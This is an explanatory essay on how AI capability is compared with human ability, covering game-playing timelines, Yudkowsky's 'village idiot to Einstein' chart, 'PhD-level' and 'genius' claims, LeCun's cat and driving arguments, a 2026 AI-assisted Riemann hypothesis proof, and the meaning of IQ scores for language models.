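| Go | beginner | most of the way to a top professional | about 25 years |
| Checkers | able to challenge a respectable amateur (1952) | beat the second-highest-rated player ever (1994) | about 40 years |
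| Jeopardy! | the level of a weaker champion | better than the best champion (2011) | 2 or 3 years |

The chess programs started above the level of a human beginner, which AI Impacts puts at a rating of around 800. They gained 1,500 points in forty years. At that rate, crossing the whole human range of 2,000 points would take about 53 years, which may be why Alexander speaks of fifty years for chess. The checkers figure also leaves out beginners. For the quiz show Jeopardy!, AI Impacts guesses that the distance from beginner to champion is at least four times the part its researchers could date, so the full crossing would take a decade or more.

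In Go, how long machines took to cross the human range depends heavily on where you start measuring. In 1997 the best program, Handtalk, beat an eleven-year-old who had given it a head start of 11 stones. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles, by four games to one. Getting from the first win to the second took 19 years. But as late as September 2015 no program had beaten a professional on equal terms, so programs went from below all professionals to above nearly all of them in about six months.

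Readers of Slate Star Codex offered reasons to doubt that the games are typical. Early chess programs looked ahead through possible moves, and the number of positions multiplies with every move. If a program has to consider six replies at each turn, looking one turn further takes six times the computing power. If computing power doubles every two years, that increase takes about five years, so exponential improvement in hardware gives the program only a slow, steady gain in depth. Strong human players instead recognise patterns and ignore most of the moves, and a program that learned to do the same could improve much faster.

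Another reader noticed that people hold contests between humans and machines only where both sides have a chance, so nobody organises one in compiling spreadsheets. The list therefore tends to leave out tasks where machines went from useless to unbeatable at once, as calculators did at multiplication. AI Impacts concedes that most of its cases are board games and that it hasn't looked properly into arithmetic. So these data show that machines sometimes cross the human range slowly, but not how often.

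The time machines take to cross the human range also differs greatly depending on whether we time one program or the whole field. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero started with random chess moves, trained by playing against itself, and was better than any human within hours. Researchers had worked for decades before anyone could write such a program.

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives a more recent comparison. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems worth 7 points each. In 2024 Google DeepMind reported that two of its systems had together solved four problems and scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. Outside mathematicians marked the answers, but the systems took up to three days on some problems, and people first had to translate the questions into a formal language. In 2025 a version of Google's Gemini scored 35 points within the time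 limit, working in ordinary English, and the competition's own markers confirmed the score. OpenAI announced the same result for an experimental model, but it had recruited three former medallists to mark the answers, so that score is self-reported.

The 35 points were just enough for gold, which roughly one contestant in nine won. Machines had gone from silver to gold in a year, but that is a small improvement near the top of a very selective group, and most adults would score nothing. Human mathematical ability also extends beyond gold-medal level, since the contestants are still at school and the problem setters already know the answers.

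### Yudkowsky's concession in 2025

Yudkowsky had begun to revise his view by 2023. In an interview soon after GPT-4's release, he said that the model was "hanging out for longer in a weird, near-human space" than he had pictured. In 2025, the X user julianboolean wrote that the biggest lesson of the last few years was that the chart had been completely wrong. Yudkowsky replied, "I agree that I underestimated this distance, at least partially out of youthful idealism."

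He defended part of his record in the same reply. He wrote that the distance was "less than 7% of the distance in AI's 75-year journey", and 7 per cent of 75 years is about five years. He also thought that machines had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, two OpenAI models released in 2024. On that dating, little more than a year had passed since machines reached that level, so it was too early to know how long the crossing would take.

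Yudkowsky added that he had won one of the few clear bets his peers had made against him on this point. He presumably meant his wager with the AI researcher Paul Christiano on whether a machine would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8 per cent and Yudkowsky put it at 16 per cent or more. Both thought it unlikely, and the result favours Yudkowsky by a factor of about two, which is modest evidence.

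Some readers were puzzled by the concession because they had taken the chart to be about the room above Einstein, and no recent model had any bearing on that. One reader who had welcomed the concession began to take his comment back, but Yudkowsky told him not to. Yudkowsky explained that he had been wrong about how long it would take to get from "apparently a village idiot" to "apparently Einstein", but was not retracting anything about the space above Einstein.

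Five years is a small share of 75, so the chart arguably held up fairly well as a drawing of proportions, but it was a poor forecast of speed. His 2006 draft described machines crossing the range in about a month, a scenario he hadn't found plausible in detail, and five years is sixty times as long.

The 7 per cent is also a share of time, which is a poor measure of work when effort grows. If, for illustration, the effort going into AI had doubled every two years throughout its history, the last five years would contain about 82 per cent of all the work ever done on it. In the formula T = W / R, the crossing could be short because R had become very large, even if W was most of the job.

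Several readers thought the evidence refuted the chart. They argued that people's abilities differ widely, that the similarity of their brains is almost no evidence about how widely, and that machines had crossed the human range slowly in one field after another. Somebody had already suggested a test in 2023. If GPT-2, from 2019, was roughly a chimp and GPT-4, from 2023, was somewhat above the village idiot, then the shorter step to Einstein should have taken another year at most. It took longer. The labels are debatable, since GPT-2 could write a paragraph, which a chimp can't, but had none of a chimp's physical skills. But companies have been paying for useful and plainly limited models since at least 2023, which is the long middle stage that a narrow human range was supposed to rule out.

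Others think only the timing was wrong, and some of them doubt even that. One argued that a climb from the village idiot to Einstein would look almost vertical in the history of AI even if it took another ten years and two theoretical breakthroughs. That is fair on the scale of centuries, but people had expected a faster climb. In his debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky had described a rise to far beyond human ability over "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". Alexander once illustrated a "hard takeoff" with a machine that was as smart as a cow on 1 January and had proved the Riemann hypothesis by 1 February.

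A different explanation is that language models climbed slowly because they learned from human text. Training takes a model from random output to roughly the level of a mediocre human in months, because the internet contains a vast amount of mediocre human writing. People as able as Einstein haven't produced nearly as much text, so researchers have to find each further improvement themselves. On this account, which Yudkowsky seems to share, the slow climb reflects the training data, and the distance between two human minds may still be small. AlphaZero fits this explanation well, since it didn't learn from human games and passed through the human range in hours.

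The older chess programs don't fit this explanation well, because they didn't learn by imitating people either and still needed forty years to cross the human range. Another participant objected that measured progress had not slowed once models reached a roughly human level. If anything, the length of the tasks they could complete had grown faster since GPT-4. A shortage of brilliant text should have visibly slowed that growth, unless new training methods made up for the shortage at about the right time.

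Finally, some people say that current systems don't test the chart. A language model may know far more than any professor and fail at things the village idiot does every day, so it has no clear place between him and Einstein. One contributor still expects a crossing much like the one on the chart once someone builds a fully general machine intelligence. Another asked why anyone would call today's models village idiots if "intelligence" is supposed to mean whatever allowed humans to reshape the world.

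This defence could be correct, but if GPT-4 and its successors are too unlike a human mind to be evidence against the chart, their progress can't be evidence for it either. Yudkowsky then couldn't use his five years or his winning bet to support it. The defence also leaves forecasters with no way to recognise when a machine has reached the village idiot's level, so they wouldn't know when to start timing.

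## What is claimed when a model is called a PhD, a genius or less clever than a cat?

Executives at AI companies have mostly compared models with levels of schooling, from preschool to the doctorate. These levels sound more exact than "village idiot" because schools and universities set exams. Other people compare models with geniuses, small children or cats.

### The school ladder

The best-known version is a chart in *Situational Awareness*, an essay that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He labelled GPT-2, from 2019, a preschooler, GPT-3 an elementary schooler and GPT-4 a smart high-schooler. The chart's vertical axis shows "effective compute", the computation that went into a model adjusted for how efficiently its developers used it, on a logarithmic scale where each step is a tenfold increase. Aschenbrenner estimated that GPT-4 was roughly five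 steps above GPT-2 and expected about five more steps by 2027. He therefore expected another jump as large as the one from preschooler to high-schooler, which would lead to an automated AI researcher or engineer.

He supported the labels with samples of the models' writing and with exam results for GPT-4. GPT-2 could sometimes produce a coherent paragraph but struggled to count to five, while GPT-4 beat most high-school students on the exams they take for college. He called the comparison with humans flawed but still informative, which is fair. But his axis measures what developers put into the models, and he added the school levels to it by judgement. Even if compute keeps growing on schedule, that doesn't show that the levels are equally far apart.

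Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, described a similar progression that month in a public conversation at Dartmouth College. She put GPT-3 at "toddler-level intelligence" and GPT-4 at the level of a smart high-schooler, and expected "PhD intelligence for specific tasks" in about a year and a half. She referred to the trajectory of improvement but cited no test.

Altman dropped the words "for specific tasks" when OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. He said that GPT-3 had been like talking to a high-school student and GPT-4 like talking to a college student, whereas GPT-5 was like "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything". His comparison describes what a conversation feels like. OpenAI also published scores on tests of mathematics, programming and science, which support a narrower claim. Users soon found that GPT-5 could miscount the b's in "blueberry", answering three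 instead of two.

| Model | Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Murati, June 2024 | Altman, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | preschooler | – | – |
| GPT-3 | elementary schooler | toddler | high-school student |
| GPT-4 | smart high-schooler | smart high-schooler | college student |
| Next | automated AI researcher or engineer | PhD, for specific tasks | PhD-level expert in anything (GPT-5) |

In the table, GPT-3 is called a toddler, an elementary schooler and a high-school student, labels that span most of childhood. None of the three speakers supported their label with results from real children, so there is no way to tell which of them was right.

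The ladder also combines several kinds of human difference. A high-schooler is ahead of a preschooler mostly because of thirteen more years of growth and teaching, which nearly every healthy child gets. In rich countries, little more than one adult in a hundred has a doctorate, and those who do were already unusually good at school, so the gap between a high-schooler and a PhD is partly a result of selection. School also makes pupils better at many subjects, while a doctorate makes someone an expert in one small part of one subject. A model that knows a lot about everything but hasn't spent years on any single problem doesn't fit anywhere on this ladder.

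### What a "PhD-level" score measures

The usual evidence that a model is at PhD level is its score on GPQA Diamond, the set of science questions on which leading models had overtaken the average expert. David Rein and colleagues published the full benchmark, GPQA, in 2023. They hired 61 freelancers who had PhDs or were working towards them to write multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry and answer each other's. In their own field, the freelancers got 65 per cent right. Equally educated people from other fields got 34 per cent, even though they could search the web and typically spent more than half an hour on a question.

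Each question has four options, so someone who guesses every time will average 25 per cent. If a person knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, the expected score s is

s = k + (1 − k)/4

By this formula, the people working outside their field knew only about 12 per cent of the answers. The estimate is rough because people can often rule out an option or two without knowing the answer.

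The Diamond set is the 198 questions, out of 448, for which experts agreed on the answer and most people from other fields got it wrong. In 2024 OpenAI recruited its own experts with PhDs to answer this set, and they averaged 69.7 per cent. Its model o1 scored just under 80 per cent. OpenAI said this did not make o1 more capable than a PhD "in all respects", only better at some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve. A year later it reported 88.4 per cent for the strongest version of GPT-5, and in February 2026 Google reported 94.3 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's score means about eleven wrong answers, against sixty for the experts. With so few questions left to get right, the set can hardly distinguish newer models from one another.

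These figures compare the model with a panel of people, because physicists answered the physics questions and chemists the chemistry questions. No single member of the panel would have reached the panel's score. On the full benchmark, suppose that each of the three fields supplied a third of the questions. A physicist would get 65 per cent on one third and 34 per cent on the others:

(65 + 34 + 34)/3 ≈ 44 per cent

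A model that scored 50 would therefore beat nearly any individual PhD on the whole exam but lose to each of them in their own subject. "Better than a PhD" could mean better on the whole exam or better in the PhD's own subject. Models met the first standard earlier because it is easier, and the best models have now met both on this kind of question.

Answering questions of this kind is a small part of a doctorate. A student spends perhaps four years, or about 7,000 working hours, on a thesis, and has to find a worthwhile unsolved problem, notice when an experiment has gone wrong, give up on ideas that fail, and defend the result before examiners who know the subject. GPQA questions are already written and have known answers. The agents in *Into the Unknown* had to do more open-ended work, and all of their papers fell short. Altman said at the GPT-5 launch that the model lacked the ability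 to keep learning from what it came across after release, and doctoral students spend most of their time learning in this way.

A harder exam doesn't remove this problem. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) describes Humanity's Last Exam, 2,500 questions from more than 100 subjects, as "PhD-level". Its makers at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI received more than 70,000 attempted submissions from experts worldwide. They automatically rejected every question that existing models could answer, which left about 13,000 for human reviewers to choose from. At launch in January 2025 the best model scored only 8.3 per cent, partly because of this filtering. Thirteen months later a version of Gemini scored 48.4 per cent, while human experts get about 90 per cent in their own fields.

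One question in Humanity's Last Exam is who Jason's maternal great-grandfather was in Greek mythology. A classicist may well know the answer without a doctorate, and so may a schoolchild who loves the myths. "Humanity's Last Exam" states that high accuracy "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities".

At the All-In Summit, a technology conference, in September 2025, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis called it "nonsense" to describe current systems as PhD intelligences. He agreed that they had some PhD-level abilities, but said they did not perform at that level in every area. The same chatbot could fail at high-school mathematics or simple counting if someone phrased the question a certain way.

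If "across the board" means in every subject, Hassabis is asking for more than any human PhD has, since a historian with a doctorate can't do graduate chemistry. His point about counting is much stronger. People who hire a physicist assume that she can also count, read a map and tell them when she doesn't know something, because nearly everyone who gets a physics doctorate can. The degree is a useful signal largely because these abilities come with it. A model's score on physics questions doesn't justify the same assumptions, so the label "PhD-level" leads people to expect abilities that nobody has tested.

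### Many geniuses, or one discovery

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, uses a higher reference point than a PhD. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a future AI that is "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields". It would be able to work on its own for days or weeks, would absorb information and act at 10 to 100 times human speed, and would run as millions of copies that could work separately or together. He sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

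In Amodei's phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", only "geniuses" compares the machine with a person. "Country" refers to the number of copies, and the phrase leaves out their speed. All three affect how much work gets done. A million copies at ten times human speed supply as much working time as ten million people. They could transform an industry even if each was merely competent, whereas a single copy of a genius might change very little. Someone could therefore reject the claim about genius and still accept much of what Amodei predicts. Because the phrase contains no numbers, it is also easy to strengthen the claim without anyone noticing. In a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei imagined a country of 50 million, all far more capable than any Nobel prize winner.

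Speed helps less when a project involves waiting. Suppose a share w of the time goes on waiting for something that can't be hurried, such as cells growing or patients responding to a drug, and the machine does everything else s times as fast. Then the whole project runs faster by a factor of

1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

If half of a project's time is spent waiting, a machine that thinks 100 times as fast as a human finishes it only about twice as fast. Amodei accepts that the physical world sets limits, but predicts that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. For a machine thinking at 100 times human speed to finish one project ten times as fast, waiting could take up no more than about 9 per cent of the original time. Running experiments side by side with many copies, or replacing slow experiments with better ones, could loosen this limit. The gain would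 then depend on laboratories and clever design as well as on fast thinking.

Copies also differ from the population of a country in that they may all make the same mistakes. If each of three independent reviewers misses an error with a probability of 20 per cent, all three miss it with a probability of 0.8 per cent:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

If three copies of one model have exactly the same blind spot, the probability remains 20 per cent. Real copies fall between these cases, because developers can give them different instructions and the same model doesn't always produce the same answer. A million copies are still likely to produce fewer independent ideas than a million people with different educations.

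Hassabis prefers to ask for a single discovery. In February 2026 he suggested training a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it could find general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as Einstein did in 1915. He considers this a true test of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with the full range of human mental abilities. The result would be easier to judge than a claim of "genius", because physicists can recognise the equations of general relativity but there is no agreed way to measure genius.

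The choice of training cutoff makes a big difference. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity, argued that nobody in a closed box can tell gravity from acceleration, and predicted that gravity bends light, though by only half the correct amount. A system trained up to 1911 could learn all of that from its training text, but one trained up to 1900 would have to work it out first. Either system would also have far less text to learn from than today's models, so a failure might reflect the shortage of old documents more than the training method.

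The examiners could also give the answer away. Because they know what they are looking for, they could encourage a system whenever it moved in the right direction, or run it ten thousand times and pick the one good attempt. Einstein had no examiner, but he could check his theory against the orbit of Mercury, which astronomers already knew drifts by 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory predicts. A fair test would require the system to choose its own best theory by checks of this kind before anyone looked at the results.

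The test has shifted from genius, a lasting quality of a person that is supposed to show in many problems, to a single event, the discovery of relativity. Success would be impressive evidence of ability in theoretical physics, but it wouldn't show that the system could run a laboratory or learn a new job. Failure would show even less, since nearly every physicist also scores zero on Yudkowsky's count of who has invented general relativity.

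### Cats and small children

Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, compares machines with animals. In May 2024, he replied to a public warning about controlling machines much smarter than people. He wrote that somebody needed at least the hint of a design for a system "smarter than a house cat" before this became urgent. In interviews that year, he explained that cats understand the physical world, remember what happened to them, and can plan. He thought language models did these things badly or not at all.

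The cat was a good choice for LeCun's purpose because a cat can judge a jump onto a shelf it has never seen, and no robot of the time could do all that a cat does around a house. But a cat can't translate a letter, so the comparison only puts machines below cats if physical skill counts for more than language. LeCun thinks it does, because he believes machines need to understand the physical world before they can reason well about anything else. The cat illustrates this theory of how intelligence develops but doesn't prove it.

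He has a numerical argument as well, which Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người*, a Vietnamese news report, sets out. A typical large language model learns from about 20 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that such models process. At three bytes each, this is 60 terabytes of text. A child of four has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that visual information reaches the brain at 2 megabytes per second:

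16,000 × 3,600 × 2 MB ≈ 115 TB

So a four-year-old has taken in more data through their eyes than the model has from a large part of the world's writing. LeCun concludes that text alone won't be enough to reach human intelligence.

The multiplication is correct, but bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. One second of looking at a wall is nearly the same as the next, whereas people write things down partly because they are worth knowing. Children born blind also grow up to be intelligent, without any of those 115 terabytes. Still, LeCun's figures make it hard to dismiss a child's early years as a time without training, which caused trouble for him in November 2026.

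### Musk, LeCun and the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Two days later Elon Musk replied on X to a post about the proof. Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’ as Meta AI chief warns* quotes his reply: "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity". The "singularity" is a hypothetical period in which AI far surpasses people and speeds up technological development. According to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), Musk neither named a model nor gave specific evidence.

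LeCun answered a few hours later in a post that NDTV (2026) prints in full. He wrote that we have superintelligence but still no "level-5" self-driving, meaning cars that can drive themselves anywhere in all conditions. He noted that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours of practice, while Musk's companies have billions of hours of training data. He also said robots can't come close to what an eight-year-old does "with no prior training", and added, "let's not talk about cats". He called this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence".

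Musk's example was at least sound, as far as anyone can tell. Alpöge had published the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each logical step. Such a check can go wrong mainly if the theorem in the code isn't the one mathematicians care about, or if the checking program has a bug. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its mathematical library, certified the statement as well as the proof and used several separate checkers. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect argument.

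The mathematician Michael Rubinstein repeated the work at the University of Waterloo. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files passed and that the results rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. Five days after the announcement, a team at Anthropic posted a version that passed six checkers and had about 76,000 lines of code, down from 17 million.

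Human understanding is much further behind. Rubinstein is using three AI systems to help him write an account that mathematicians can read. His draft of 22 November has 265 pages and reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen other statements, none of which it proves outright. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge admits he doesn't understand all the arguments himself. He also caused needless confusion by claiming that the written proof ran to over 250,000 pages. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) explains that he later called this a joke and apologised.

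The Clay Mathematics Institute has not yet decided whether to award its million-dollar prize for a solution. Its rules require a qualifying publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026), the institute describes the proof as "found and formally verified" and expects the route to "rigorous human understanding" to be arduous. The proof is therefore very unlikely to be wrong, but mathematicians have barely begun the usual process of absorbing it.

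It is less clear whose achievement the proof was. In an account that thezvi quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he had a plan to combine two ideas that already worked in a simpler setting, and he steered Claude to the corresponding situation for the real problem. From there, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me". Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse, in a news report that Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reproduces. The comparison suggests that Alpöge would have failed without Claude and that Claude might have failed without him. The proof itself doesn't show how far Claude would have got alone.

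The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* quotes the mathematician Eugenia Cheng, who doubts that the proof was mathematics at all. She compares it to a helicopter flying to the top of Everest, which would be a triumph for helicopters but would have nothing to do with mountaineering. Her objection matters less to someone who wants to know what machines can do than to someone who values the climb, because the helicopter does reach the top. But we admire climbers at the summit partly for the strength and judgement they needed to get there, and a helicopter needn't have either. Similarly, we can't assume that a system which proves a great theorem has the other abilities a human would have needed to prove it.

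Musk and LeCun were talking about different tasks. Musk chose a problem that the best mathematicians had failed to solve for 167 years, while LeCun chose tasks that ordinary teenagers and children can do. Both could be right about their examples, and they mostly seem to have been.

Their disagreement depends on the meaning of "superintelligence", which has no agreed threshold, as NDTV points out. In his 2014 book, Bostrom defined it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. LeCun has the better argument under that definition, because one brilliant success can't establish that superintelligence has arrived, while a clear failure in an important domain counts heavily against it. If Musk only meant that a machine had outdone every human at something very hard, driving has no bearing on his claim. But calculators had done that at arithmetic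 long before, and nobody took it as a sign of the singularity.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, tried to justify inferring general superiority from one success. Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* quotes him as calling the proof "the absolute pinnacle of intellectual accomplishment". He argued that a machine capable of it has enough raw intelligence for nearly every other field, and lacks only things such as specialised knowledge and practical know-how. He added that many physicists would consider the atomic bomb a "homework problem" by comparison.

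Wang's argument works if tasks have a single order of difficulty, so that whoever can do the hardest can do the rest. LeCun's examples contradict this, since driving is much easier than the Riemann hypothesis for people but has so far been harder for machines. Wang could reply that machines only need more know-how to drive. But if know-how includes everything a machine still can't do, no failure could count against his claim.

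Both sides had chosen their tasks before seeing the results. thezvi quotes Yudkowsky's remark that, over three decades, people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the result that would signal dangerously advanced AI. This makes the proof much better evidence than a solution to a problem chosen because a model had solved it. Only a week earlier, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had expected a proof around 2035. On LeCun's side, self-driving cars have been a public goal for decades, and he had been talking about cats since at least 2024.

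One of several replies from LeCun's critics on X was that self-driving cars already exist, drive better than humans and carry paying customers. Companies such as Waymo do run taxis without drivers, and Waymo's own researchers have found that its taxis have fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same areas. But the taxis operate only where the company has decided they can. LeCun was asking for a car that can go anywhere, while his critic was talking about safety on the roads where the cars already go. A 17-year-old with 20 hours of practice can attempt almost any road but is among the more dangerous drivers on it. Which of the two drives "better" depends on whether range or safety matters more.

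Another reply was that "technically the 17 year old had 17 years of training". On LeCun's own figures of 4,000 waking hours a year and 20 hours of driving practice, a 17-year-old has had about 68,000 hours of experience, and the practice is 0.03 per cent of that. Before her first lesson she can already judge distances, knows that a child may run after a ball, and can guess from a cyclist's glance where he is about to turn, so the lessons only have to teach her the car and the rules of the road. Similarly, the eight-year-old has had no training in a particular task but a great deal in moving about the world. LeCun counts that experience as data when he argues that text isn't enough.

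Still, the reply doesn't fully answer him. If Musk's companies have even one billion hours of data, that is as much as about 15,000 teenagers have had in their whole lives:

1,000,000,000 / 68,000 ≈ 14,700

Even with all 17 years included, the teenager learns from far less experience than the machines do. Part of the explanation may be that she can try things out, while a recording of someone else's driving only shows what that driver did. Evolution also prepared her to see and move before she was born, which a count of her hours of experience leaves out. But these are reasons why people learn to drive so efficiently, so they don't contradict LeCun's complaint that machines don't.

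A third critic told LeCun that he sounded "like I did in 2024 mocking ChatGPT" for miscounting the r's in "strawberry". Newer models can count them, and anyone who had treated that failure as a permanent limit was wrong. Machines may also learn to drive in all conditions. This is a good reason to date any list of things that machines can't do, but the list can still be right when it is written. In November 2026 no company had a car that could drive anywhere a teenager could.

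## What do IQ scores and exam percentiles mean for a machine?

An IQ score or an exam percentile seems a firmer comparison than "genius" or "PhD-level" because it comes with a test and a group of people who took one. In July 2026, the Taiwanese news site ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had scored 136, higher than 99 per cent of humans according to the headline. It was the first language model to score above 130 on a test with unpublished questions. A Chinese report, 凤凰网's *GPT-5.6智商首破130天才线！比99%人类聪明* (2026), added that only about 1 per cent of people reach 130. That share is about right for 136 but too low for 130.

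The score comes from Tracking AI, a website that the television producer Maxim Lott set up with his own money. Lott writes in *About TrackingAI* that 136 is the highest score possible on the unpublished test. The model that the news reports described as breaking through a barrier had reached the top of the scale. ETtoday lists several versions of GPT-5.6 at exactly 136, as one would expect if they all answered nearly everything correctly. One of them may be much better than the others, but this test can't measure the difference, and no later model can score higher on it.

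### How Tracking AI turns answers into an IQ

Tracking AI uses two tests. One is the public online test from Mensa Norway, a branch of the society for people with high IQs. It has 35 puzzles, each a grid of shapes with one piece missing, and the highest possible score is 151. The other is the Offline Test, whose questions Lott keeps private. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* reports that the Offline Test has 100 questions, but Lott's description of his method doesn't confirm this.

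Some models receive the puzzles as pictures and others as text. Lott began putting them into words in March 2024, after GPT-4 had failed on the pictures partly because it misread them. In *AIs ranked by IQ* (2024) he explains that he wanted descriptions so precise that a clever blind person could draw the puzzle from them. With their help GPT-4 averaged 13 correct answers, which gave it an IQ of 85. Mensa Norway doesn't give scores below that, so Lott extended the scale himself at 3 IQ points per question. With six options per puzzle, someone who guesses every time will get 35/6 ≈ 5.83 right on average:

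85 − 3 × (13 − 5.83) ≈ 63.5

Lott gives 63.5 as the IQ score for random guessing. On the bell curve, about one person in 130 scores below that. A program that picks answers at random has no reasoning ability, so even at the bottom of the scale the same score means different things for a person and a machine.

Tracking AI's main figure is normally an average of up to seven recent runs. Lott explains in *Frequently Asked Questions* that the site repeats a question up to ten times if a model refuses to answer. If it keeps refusing, the site counts the most recent answer the model ever gave. These rules are sensible for comparing chatbots, but nobody who takes a human IQ test is scored this way.

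### Why the two tests disagree

In 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 136 on the public test and 116 on the unpublished one. About one person in seven scores above 116. CryptoSlate reports a larger gap for the older GPT-4o, which scored 95 on the public test and 64 on the unpublished one. Guessing on the public test earns about 64.

The obvious explanation is that the models' training data included the public questions or discussions of them. TechRadar's *AI took a huge leap in IQ* gives this as the reason for having an offline test, and says its designers meant it to be as hard as the public one. But The Deep Dive's *OpenAI’s Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test* reports that o1, which got 25 of the 35 public questions right in 2024, kept its large lead over other models when Lott used questions none of them could have seen. So o1's lead was probably a real difference between models, even if its IQ score was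 too high.

The two scales also have different maximum scores. A model that answers everything correctly gets 151 on the public test and 136 on Lott's own test, a 15-point gap that has nothing to do with memory. Lott predicted in 2024 that AIs would start breaking 140 in 2026. CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* shows he was right on the public test, but the prediction could never have come true on his own test because its maximum is below 140.

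Showing that the two tests are equally hard for people would require giving both to the same group. Lott's account of his method mentions no such group. Unless one exists, the Offline Test has no reference population of its own, and the 99 per cent of humans GPT-5.6 supposedly beat did not take the same test.

The form of the questions can matter even more than whether they are public. Ekonomim's *En akıllı yapay zeka hangisi?*, a Turkish report, lists the public-test scores for April 2026, with separate entries for text and pictures:

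| Model | Puzzles as text | Puzzles as pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 Expert Mode | 145 | 133 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 133 | 139 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 130 | 82 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 110 | 79 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 73 | 145 |

Claude Opus 4.6 scores either in the top 2 or 3 per cent of humanity or in the bottom eighth, depending on how it receives the same 35 puzzles. One reason may be that the text versions are easier. Much of the difficulty is in noticing which features of the shapes matter, and whoever writes "a black triangle with a dot in its upper corner" has already picked them out. That can't explain why GPT-5.4 Pro scored only 73 with text, which by Lott's 2024 conversion means about nine correct answers, three more than guessing would give. It solves nearly every puzzle from pictures, so it surely didn't lack the reasoning, and some problem with the format seems more likely.

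Another site, Ryan Shea's AI IQ, estimates models' IQs without giving them an IQ test. *AI benchmarking site maps LLMs on a human IQ scale* explains that Shea combines 12 AI benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam and the research-level mathematics of FrontierMath, and converts the results into IQ points with curves he designed. GPT-5.5 scored in the mid-130s. Although close to GPT-5.6's 136, this score depends on Shea's judgement of how rare each benchmark score would be among people, nearly all of whom would score zero on FrontierMath. The site also estimates emotional intelligence, partly with a test that Claude marks. VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* reports that Shea applies a penalty of 200 Elo points to correct for Claude's possible bias towards Anthropic's models. The penalty may be about right, but it is another way the final number depends on Shea's choices.

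### What connects a score with an ability

For people, norms show how rare an IQ score is, and follow-up studies show what people with that score tend to do later. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of research that applies psychological tests to language models, calls the link to later outcomes predictive validity and mentions job performance as an example. In 2022 the psychologist Paul Sackett and colleagues estimated a correlation of about 0.31 between tests of general mental ability and job performance, compared with the earlier usual figure of 0.51. The square of 0.31 is about 0.1, so the scores account for roughly a tenth of the variation in workers' performance.

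Those studies followed people, and their results needn't hold for machines, as with vocabulary tests. Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here’s What I Discovered* describes giving ChatGPT parts of a standard human test. Someone who explains "gadget" as a thing like a phone gets one point, and someone who calls it a small device for a specific task gets two. ChatGPT got full marks, often with more detail than the manual requires. In people, a large vocabulary is a sign of wider ability because those who grow up in the same country meet broadly similar amounts of language, and those who retain more of it tend to be good at other mental tasks. ChatGPT's training text was far larger than anyone could read in a lifetime and surely included dictionaries, so we can infer little from its full marks about how well it learns or reasons.

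*Machine Psychometrics* (2026) therefore argues that researchers must check a test afresh when they give it to machines. The test has to be reliable, meaning that the same model gets similar results on another day or with a slightly different prompt. It also has to be valid, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to measure. For Tracking AI, one could check whether the IQs of a few dozen models predict how well they do paid work. A strong correlation would show that the test is useful for ranking models, but not that a model with an IQ of 136 can do what a person with that IQ can do.

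That further step requires measurement invariance, which means that the test measures the same thing in the same way in both groups. Suppose two children are equally good at arithmetic, but one is still learning English. If the test consists of English word problems, she will probably score lower, so the test isn't invariant between the two groups. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the formal condition:

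F(x | w, v) = F(x | w)

Here x is the test score, F is the distribution of scores, w is the trait the test is meant to measure, and v is the group. The equation requires that candidates with the same level of the trait have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to.

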